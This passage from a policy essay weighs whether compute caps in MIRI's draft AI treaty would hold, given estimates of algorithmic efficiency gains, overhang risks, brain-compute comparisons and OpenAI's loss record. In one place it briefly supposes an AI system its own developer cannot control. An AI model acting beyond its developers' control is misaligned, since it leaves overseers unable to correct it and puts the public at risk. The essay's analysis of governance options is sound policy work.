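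The estimate is reassuring only if algorithms stay as they are this year. If the world has about eight billion phones and computers, 5–10% of them is 400 to 800 million. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training a model as good as today's frontier would take two to three million devices after five years. Criminals have hijacked that many computers before, although slow connections would make training on them very inefficient. At MIRI's sixtyfold rate, two to four thousand devices would be enough after three years. Plan A would also require companies to publish their algorithms, so that no single company could gain a decisive lead. This might well prevent a monopoly, but it would also spread the knowledge needed to train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

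Other supporters of controls say governments would not have to let matters get that far. One argued in an online exchange that if consumer machines were a few decades from being dangerous, governments could stop research into better chips and algorithms, and use the time to build hardware that refuses to run dangerous code but keeps its owner's other activity private.

The crudest version of such hardware already exists. An iPhone or games console checks for a digital signature before it runs a program, and a law could require the same of every AI chip above a certain price. Most people would hardly notice, as long as they could still buy ordinary processors without the restriction. A more refined chip would let an inspector confirm, without seeing the code or data, that a job had stayed within the limits.

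Progress on verification looks most likely in data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that governments could probably verify rules on AI development there within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions. One scheme involves installing special-purpose verification hardware. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have physical access to the chips and move towards tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer visits.

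None of this shows that the same can be done for laptops. People would keep using billions of old machines that lack the new hardware. A chip would also have to detect forbidden training, which consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as many harmless programs, and it isn't clear that it could do so without exposing the harmless ones. If it relied on signatures instead, whoever issued them would have much of the power that critics worry about. The surveillance objection is therefore weak against a ten-year halt but much stronger against a fifty-year one, unless research on algorithms stops.

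### Progress stored up behind the limit

A limit that works for a while could also make things worse when it ends. Under a cap, factories would keep producing chips and some researchers might keep finding better methods, but nobody could combine them in a large training run. If the cap suddenly disappeared, developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. People who worry about this call the unused potential an overhang.

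A developer freed from the 10^24 FLOP limit could immediately attempt a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the limit and the size of the largest run in 2025. The chips would be available, because the draft provides for tracking new chips rather than ending their production, and it lets people keep using existing AI in data centres. If algorithms had also improved threefold a year during a five-year halt, they would add another factor of 243, and effective compute would rise about 120,000-fold in a single step. Without the halt, developers would have taken many smaller steps, with some chance to notice problems along the way.

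AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out several assumptions that the argument needs. The limit has to end suddenly, or somebody has to evade it on a large scale. If the limit holds, what developers could do without it makes no difference. If governments raise it gradually, as in Plan A, they can control how quickly developers put the accumulated progress to use. A sudden end is still quite possible, because a government might change its mind, a court might strike down the law, or news of a rival's secret project might cause a panic. The MIRI draft would be vulnerable to such a panic, since it depends on two rival powers.

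The argument also requires that developers be able to catch up to where they would have been without the halt. They might instead resume at the old pace from where they stopped, and AI Impacts expects something in between. A run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the same team did one of 10^27 the year before, because large runs cause problems that small ones don't. Another reason to doubt a full catch-up is that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing the product, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A halt would also deprive the field of revenue, investment, talented staff and better AI tools, which normally speed up progress.

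Finally, the argument requires that late, rapid progress be worse than early, steady progress. There is a reasonable case that it is, since safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous ones, and a sudden jump would give them less time with those models. MIRI could answer that researchers may use the halt to solve problems that a few extra months with strong models would not solve, and that even a halt ending in a rush postpones the danger.

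Banning research reduces one part of the overhang but may enlarge another. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unspent investment, hardware and software efficiency as separate overhangs, and concludes that shrinking one enlarges the others. In its scenario with little time left before advanced AI, pausing software research can greatly increase the maximum speed of the later takeoff, partly because more automated researchers could run at the start. The model is a simple illustration of a risk, and its conclusion doesn't apply to a treaty that also limits chips and never ends abruptly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a milder conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), warning that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

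Overhang is therefore mainly an argument against a halt whose supporters cannot sustain it or have no plan for ending it, and only a weak one against a halt that lasts. But the first two objections are reasons to think that many halts would not last, which makes the overhang objection more serious.

### What the human brain suggests

The objections so far depend on AI continuing to develop roughly as it does now. A deeper objection is that intelligence may not require much compute. People become intelligent in a couple of decades, using a brain that draws less power than most incandescent light bulbs.

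Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain at its tasks. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. One H100 chip performs about that many in practice. His estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms ranged from about 10^13 to 10^17, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

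One can estimate training compute from this rate by counting all the operations a brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second the total is roughly 10^24 FLOP.

| Brain's operations per second | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Compared with MIRI's limits | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 9.5 × 10^21 | Just below the Monitored Threshold | 7 days |
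| 10^15 | 9.5 × 10^23 | Just below the Strict Threshold | 1.9 years |
| 10^17 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 95 times the Strict Threshold | 190 years |
| 10^21 | 9.5 × 10^29 | About a million times the Strict Threshold | 1.9 million years |

At the central estimate, a lifetime of human learning would take slightly less compute than the limit MIRI chose. At the low estimate, someone could legally use that much compute in a week without telling anyone. The near match with the limit is a coincidence of round numbers, but the estimates show that the draft's limits are not low enough to rule out human-level AI on physical grounds.

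The table spans eight orders of magnitude, and even its central row depends on an assumption about what a newborn brain already contains. Carlsmith estimated what it would take to run something as capable as a brain. Multiplying by thirty years is a separate step that treats a newborn as an untrained network. Evolution had already taken hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that learns well, and a developer who had to repeat even a small part of that process would need far more than 10^24 operations. But the human genome is far too small to specify the strength of every connection in the brain, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. Evolution probably produced something closer to a learning method, and people might be able to find one by thinking and experimenting on a small scale.

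Memory may also be a constraint. The brain has around 10^14 connections, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 trillion bytes of fast memory in total, or about one byte for every 80 connections. A computer may not need to store each connection separately, but it has to match the brain in more than operations per second.

Hooker argues that today's networks learn inefficiently. Developers typically show a network every example the same number of times and adjust it to reduce its average error, so it learns common patterns early and needs much more compute to learn rare ones. A network also often loses something it knew when it learns something new. She concludes that researchers will probably replace current architectures with more efficient ones, and that a new architecture could make any existing compute threshold irrelevant.

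Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects the AI that surpasses people to come from a different paradigm, closer to the brain's learning methods, and to need few chips. On this view, the need for huge clusters is specific to large language models. A compute limit would then stop the companies everyone is watching but miss a small group with the right idea. It might even remove a warning, since such a group would have no large data centre to find and perhaps no impressive products until late in its work.

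Nobody knows how to build such a system, even though researchers have been trying to learn from the brain for as long as the field has existed. People can still expect a halt to delay the discovery for a long time if they think it would need industrial investment, but not if they think it mainly needs theoretical insight. Scher and colleagues allow for the second possibility by letting the research restrictions expand to other paradigms that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, and they admit that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. But the inspectors would have to recognise the new paradigm before it worked.

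Byrnes's argument gives reason to doubt that any compute limit high enough to permit ordinary computing can be sufficient by itself. It does not justify leaving large training runs unrestricted, because large language models might become dangerous first, in which case the limit would matter a great deal.

### Rules for capabilities and preparation for their spread

People who think a compute ban will fail still have to say what governments should do instead. Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would rank new models on an index of several measures, including tests for the particular dangers they care about, and examine the top 5–10%. This would keep their workload predictable and stop small but capable models from escaping notice.

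A rule that covers only the top 10% of models would not work as a ban. There is always a top 10%, even if every model is harmless, and if all models became twice as dangerous, the rule would still allow 90% of them. A ban based on capability needs a fixed standard of danger, but then MIRI's objection that a test comes too late if the model is already uncontrollable applies again. Testing partway through training would help, and the MIRI draft provides for it in runs above 10^22 FLOP.

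Pilz, Heim and Brown would put more effort into preparing for the spread of dangerous capabilities. The access and performance effects they describe mean that the biggest spenders see a new capability some time before it spreads more widely. Governments could use that time to require those developers to test their models and share what they find, and then to build defences before everyone else catches up. If a leading model turned out to be good at breaking into hospital computers, for example, hospitals would have some time to secure them. Governments might also intervene directly to slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

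A compute limit would interfere with this plan by removing most of the leaders' head start. This gives people who expect limits to fail a reason to prefer no limit to one that governments fail to lower.

Their alternative assumes that the first developer to build a dangerous system can keep it under control while others prepare. That is plausible if the main danger is that criminals might use the system. But MIRI fears a system that its own developer cannot control, and in that case the first developer's system would cause harm before the capability spread to anyone else.

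## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

MIRI's draft agreement uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A month after MIRI published the draft, its first named author, Aaron Scher, estimated that developers were catching up with existing models several times faster than that. Other estimates range from under twofold to several hundredfold a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things.

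### Threefold a year

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. They recorded each model's parameter count, the amount of training data, and how accurately it predicted unseen text. They then fitted a statistical model in which models trained later predict text more accurately with the same number of parameters and amount of data. On this fit, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch AI, where lead author Anson Ho works, now gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for this yearly factor. If a dangerous capability needed a hundred times more compute than the law allowed, algorithmic progress would bring it within the limit in about eleven years at the bottom of that range and about thirteen months at the top.

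Ho and colleagues' threefold figure covers only pre-training. It excludes gains from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and came after the period they studied. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, these models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, showed in 2025 how this could bias the result. If the developers with the best methods also do the largest training runs, some of the improvement that came from methods will be attributed to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. If the best methods belong to developers with small budgets, who need them most, the estimate will be too high.

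In Whitfill's simulation, the error reached a factor of four in either direction. He also speculatively applied some experimental results and found weak evidence that the published rate was nine times too high. If the exponential growth rate were nine times lower, threefold yearly progress would become about 13% a year. Ho describes this as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But Whitfill's own estimate, made with Snodin and Becker, was also threefold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

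Developers' methods differ. Readers of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by Steven Byrnes, discussed Gopher, a model family that DeepMind trained in 2021. Gopher matched two families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Judged by dates alone, these three families would suggest that methods had got worse. DeepMind may have had better algorithms or better data, since it trained on about twenty times as much text from books.

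### Scher's estimate

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the rate for recent models, with post-training included. Scher took training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. He then plotted their compute against their release dates and fitted a line, whose slope gives the rate of progress at that score.

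| Score reached | Models that set a new low | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |

A 30,000-fold annual fall in compute requirements is implausible at any score. The line for a score of 45 covers only seven months and starts with Grok 3, for which xAI used a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week.

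Scher combined the lines by averaging the logarithms of their rates, weighting each score by how much he trusted it and giving no weight to scores of 50 and above. This gave 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60. The unweighted median was 16-fold. Removing the strange line at 45 lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold but hardly changes the median, so 16 is a better summary of these data than the 60 in the title. Taking other people's work into account as well, Scher estimates that compute requirements fall about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

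The two Qwen models that Scher used as a sanity check are easier to interpret than the lines. The older model took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the newer one 7.8 × 10^23, a fall of about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length, and used about 60 million tokens to answer the index's questions, against 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the whole index cost about $38 on the newer model and $3.40 on the older. Part of Alibaba's saving in training therefore came from shifting computation to inference, which its users paid for. The longer reasoning can't explain the whole saving, though, because the two models also scored about the same before post-training.

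### Objections and a prediction

Several people questioned Scher's analysis online. One suspected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. In this critic's view, both had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with less. Catching up with OpenAI or Google, the critic thought, might take much longer. When Scher removed both models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result, but still thought the average was too sensitive to single models.

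Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Because Scher's method picks the model with the lowest compute at each score, any model whose compute Epoch AI has badly underestimated will determine the trend. Such errors produced an estimate of 200-fold a year in an early version of the analysis, before Scher found and corrected them. His data also contain few weak models from before 2023, so GPT-4 is the starting point for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20. A model could surely have scored 5 with much less compute than GPT-4 used, so the fall from that starting point looks too steep. The data also leave out most of the best American closed models, because their developers rarely disclose compute, and this could bias the estimate in either direction.

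The critic also pointed out that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and that more test questions are leaking into training data. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. The index also favours recent models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained for two years earlier. So the compute needed for a given level of practical ability has probably fallen more slowly than the compute needed for a given score.

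They disagreed more about inference costs. The critic argued that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the total cost of a capability, because reasoning models use so much compute at inference. Scher replied that a new training method that makes models more capable is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was. He added that running costs are too small to matter for most dangerous uses, citing research in which models hacked software for about $24 per successful attack. Scher's view is more useful for a ban on training runs, because the main question is whether somebody can lawfully train the model at all. Inference costs would matter more for a plan that needed thousands of copies working for months, such as automating AI research.

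DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored 65.9 on the index. Scher made a testable prediction that a year later, the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, with an interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. They disagreed mostly about how much to trust the method, since both thought threefold a year understated catch-up progress.

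The date has passed, but it is still unclear whether the prediction came true. Checking it requires a model with a reliable estimate of its training compute and a score comparable with those of September 2025. Scher expected the makeup of the index to change, which could make scores harder to compare.

The most relevant result is in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), published three weeks before the deadline by Magic, a small American company that builds coding models. It describes a Magic model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a newer and larger DeepSeek model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 and slightly less than Scher predicted, at a cost of around $500,000. The result makes Scher's prediction look plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Magic compared how well the two models predict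 text before any post-training, and a model can do that well without scoring 65 on a set of benchmarks.

Magic also trained a model with ten times as much compute, close to the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's treaty. This model predicted text better than every openly available base model Magic tested. The company estimates that training an equally good model with DeepSeek's methods would cost over $100 million. The saving varied by subject: compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was 127-fold on mathematical reasoning and 21-fold on mathematics papers. Magic gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport.

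### Other ways to measure it

Ho and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts many benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k log₁₀F + b

Here b stands for the quality of the developer's methods and data, and k for how much capability each tenfold increase in compute buys. Within one generation of Meta's Llama models, the methods stay much the same while the compute varies, so Ho and colleagues used these models to estimate k. They then calculated b for all the other models and measured how fast it rose. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the yearly efficiency gain, in powers of ten.

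Their main result was sixfold a year, with intervals from 2 to 50 depending on the model family they used. An ordinary regression gave 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40. Drawing lines through the most efficient models, much as Scher later did, gave a central figure of 10-fold and a spread from 2 to 400. They put this result in an appendix because they considered it less reliable.

Scher thinks they had this the wrong way round. Their main method estimates k from only twelve Llama models, and a small error in k makes a large difference. If k were half their estimate, sixfold progress would become 36-fold. Scher also objects that they tried to exclude distilled models. Developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones, so he sees no reason to leave out the resulting savings. His argument is especially strong for the MIRI draft, which would let people keep the models they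 already have.

Ho reviewed all these estimates in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess was that the training compute needed, including post-training, falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, but he warned that this guess could easily change. A simple comparison in the essay implies slower progress, of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Anthropic once informally estimated, without giving its reasoning, that post-training improves threefold a year. If pre-training does too, the combined rate would be about ninefold, close to Ho's guess.

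Prices provide another check. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. They attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

The price of each token has fallen much faster. Scher calculates a median fall of 37-fold a year for a given score, but newer models use many more tokens to answer the same question. He treats the price evidence as only a small reason to lower his estimate, because prices reflect inference, and a developer can often make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training.

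### What the estimates contain

Byrnes doubts that most of these figures describe better algorithms in the ordinary sense. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, improvements to the core learning method have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Using many specialised "experts" inside a model accounts for perhaps two- or threefold of this, and five other well-known changes together account for less than 1.5-fold. He says he is far from an expert on the subject. One reader replied with a long list of newer techniques that Byrnes's main source had not tested, including an optimizer called Muon that might halve the compute needed by itself.

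If he is right, the progress since 2018 must have come largely from other sources. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so some measured progress may come from scaling up an old invention. Much of the rest comes from better data, including data that stronger models generate. Byrnes leaves post-training out of his efficiency figure because he does not think efficiency is a good way to measure it. A reader objected that post-training does save compute, since a smaller model with it can match a larger one without it.

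Byrnes also doubts a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year. That rate would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds absurd. He suspects that Amodei is counting engineering work that makes better use of the chips. For example, a company might move to a larger cluster, find that its chips run at 40% of their full speed instead of 60%, and spend months getting back to 60%. This work saves a lot of money, but an inspector would count the same number of operations before and after. Treaty drafters should therefore leave such gains out when deciding how fast to lower a limit on operations, though the gains do affect what sixteen chips can do in a year.

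Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a recent open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving might combine a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from better use of it, 5-fold from better learning methods and 8-fold from better data. Only the better methods and data reduce the number of operations needed for training. By this breakdown, they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

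Byrnes was guessing at these factors, but an experiment points to a similar figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on many combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

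These lower figures don't refute Scher's. Patel and Han's largest runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the Strict Threshold would allow. The transformer's growing advantage hardly appears at that size, and Patel and Han suggest that better model designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible. They also did not test distillation, other synthetic data or post-training. On the other hand, careful data selection may help small models more than large ones. Magic's engineers, who found much larger savings, attribute them to tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied. They also found that many tricks that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones.

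Whether a saving counts as "algorithmic" in Byrnes's sense matters little for a treaty. If a developer can match a dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP because it bought better data or trained on a stronger model's answers, the limit has still failed. The causes of the savings matter more for predicting whether progress would continue under a halt, because a treaty could affect each of them differently.

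### OpenAI's loss record

The newest evidence concerns loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use it as a shared measure of progress, and published OpenAI's own record to start them off. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. For a language model, loss is calculated from the probability p that the model gave to each token of a text it had not seen:

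L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and recent models have gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

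In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

It would be a mistake to conclude that algorithms now improve seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. A standard scaling law has the form

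L = E + A(gF)^(−α)

where F is training compute, g is the efficiency gain from better methods, A and α are constants, and E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Loss depends on the product of g and F, which is effective compute. From a fall in loss alone, nobody can tell how much came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

Even the change in effective compute is hard to work out, because it depends on E, which nobody knows precisely. If loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 and α were 0.05, near the value in early research on language models, effective compute would have grown 37-fold with E at zero and about 9,000-fold with E at 0.5. If training compute grew tenfold over the same period, better methods would account for a factor of about 4 with E at zero and 900 with E at 0.5.

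The acceleration is still surprising. As loss approaches E, steady growth in effective compute should reduce it by less and less, so either compute or efficiency probably began to grow much faster, at least for a while. One mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then train several larger models in quick succession, using compute it already had. On this account, the acceleration is a small example of the overhang that critics of a halt worry about.

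The record fits that story fairly well. Loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The post notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

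Capabilities can also improve without any fall in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after developers measure loss. The loss record also shows a break in trend that does not appear in two broad capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers think this gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

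Pachocki wants each AI company to pace itself by promising not to go below a given loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. An advantage of this is that a compute limit can go out of date as algorithms improve. If a new method lets developers reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a limit on compute becomes ten times weaker, but a limit on loss doesn't change.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response, published the company's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Inspectors from a rival state would also need to test the model on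 text its developer had never seen, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

### What a treaty should plan for

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, on nanochat | Methods and data, small models, 2019–2026 | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, very small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
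| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Scher's overall view | Catching up with existing models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |

Treaty drafters should probably plan for the compute needed for a given capability to fall 10- to 20-fold a year before any halt takes effect, and should make sure the treaty could still work at 60-fold. The higher estimates are more relevant to them because they cover recent models and account for distillation and at least some of the gains from post-training. These estimates are also the noisiest, and training for benchmarks has probably inflated them, which is a reason to prefer the lower part of Scher's range to his headline figure. Threefold remains quite possible, but it would be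 a poor basis for a treaty because lowering the limit too slowly would allow the models the treaty was meant to prevent, while lowering it too fast would mostly block harmless ones.

The choice of estimate greatly affects how quickly a compute limit would have to fall to stay equally strict. After a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to be 3.3 × 10^23 if requirements fall threefold annually, 10^23 at 10-fold, 5 × 10^22 at 20-fold and 1.7 × 10^22 at 60-fold. It would reach MIRI's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 after 4.2 years at the threefold rate and after about eighteen months at Scher's 20-fold rate.

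Scher helped write the draft treaty, but his later estimate undermines its timetable. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 20-fold a year rather than threefold, inspectors would be looking for single chips after eleven months instead of two and a half years. In the three years between the treaty's review conferences, the compute needed would fall 8,000-fold instead of 27-fold. Scher has since said he should have known that the threefold figure was too low, because it covered only pre-training.

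His revision strengthens MIRI's argument that compute limits are not enough without a ban on research, and it makes the treaty more dependent on that ban. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year and the research ban took two years to become effective, the compute needed would fall by a factor of nine in that time, which a cautious limit could allow for. At 20-fold a year, it would fall by a factor of 400, which is four times the ratio between MIRI's two main thresholds.

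## Whether a cap on compute would also slow the algorithms

Researchers have measured algorithmic progress only in years when AI companies' compute was growing. The training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year during that period. If researchers need this growth to find better methods, or if those methods help mainly in larger training runs, halting it would slow algorithmic progress too. A fixed limit would then remain effective longer than past trends suggest, and MIRI's ban on research would matter less.

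### The quarter-speed estimate

One participant in an online discussion of a halt guessed that about half of algorithmic progress, or slightly more, depends on growing hardware. On that guess, AI would improve at about a quarter of its present speed if hardware stopped growing, assuming that larger runs and better algorithms contribute equally to progress today. The halt would remove all of the contribution from larger runs and half of the contribution from better algorithms, leaving 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of current progress.

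The two contributions are probably not equal. Because they multiply, their growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the share of progress that survives is

(½ log 3) / (log 4.1 + log 3) = 0.24 / 1.09 = 22%

If algorithms improve 20-fold a year, the share is 34%. A quarter is a fair summary of that range.

But this is the speed at which the best AI systems would improve. A compute limit weakens at the speed of algorithmic progress alone, which on this guess would fall only by half. Since the gains compound, halving the speed means taking the square root of the yearly factor:

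| Yearly fall in compute needed today | Yearly fall at half speed | Time to close a 100-fold gap today | Time at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 7.7-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

A compute cap that stays effective for twice as long is well worth having, but at the faster rates of algorithmic progress it still stops working within a few years unless somebody lowers it.

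A member of a forecasting group then tested the guess on the group's own model of AI progress. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. With settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind Plan A, the automated coder arrived in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. When growth in both training compute and experiment compute stopped at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrived in 2039. Counting from the start of 2027, that is twelve years instead of three, or a quarter of the speed. Superintelligence then took well over five more years.

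In this model, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on research effort, which combines researchers' labour with the compute they have for experiments. The group estimates from interviews and surveys that ten times more experiment compute yields about 2.5 times more research effort, while a hundred times more coding labour yields only two or three times more. Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year and human labour about twofold, and the group expects both to slow somewhat by 2030. On these estimates, experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Stopping the growth of compute has no immediate effect, because existing chips still work. Algorithmic progress then falls further and further behind its old path, and over twelve years averages about half the speed it would otherwise have had.

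The match between the guess and the model is only weak confirmation, because the model's key number is a summary of AI researchers' guesses. The result also depends heavily on when compute growth stops. When it stopped at the start of 2029, a little over a year before the automated coder was due, the coder arrived in March 2031, only about a year late. Superintelligence then took four years instead of 1.33.

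The group has since moved its forecasts much earlier. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model's original method for dating the automated coder had "huge weaknesses", and they added other methods. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI would surpass human AI researchers during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, freezing compute in 2027 would be more like the run that gained one year than the run that gained nine.

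MIRI's draft would do much more than freeze compute. It would cut the largest training runs about 500-fold and leave any hidden team with sixteen chips. By the group's rule of thumb, a team that went from 100,000 chips to sixteen would progress about 32 times more slowly, so a 20-fold yearly gain would shrink to about 10%. This estimate extrapolates from survey answers about one tenfold change to almost four tenfold changes, and many small teams could pool their results. Still, it suggests that cutting the number of chips available for experiments may slow algorithmic progress more than stopping that number from growing.

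### Inventions that pay off at scale

Apart from the number of experiments it allows, compute could also matter because some inventions are scale-dependent, meaning that they save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such inventions among the main advances of 2012 to 2023.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Each change accounted for less than a twofold saving in compute. All the changes tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. With published estimates added for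 advances it didn't test, such as better data, the paper could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

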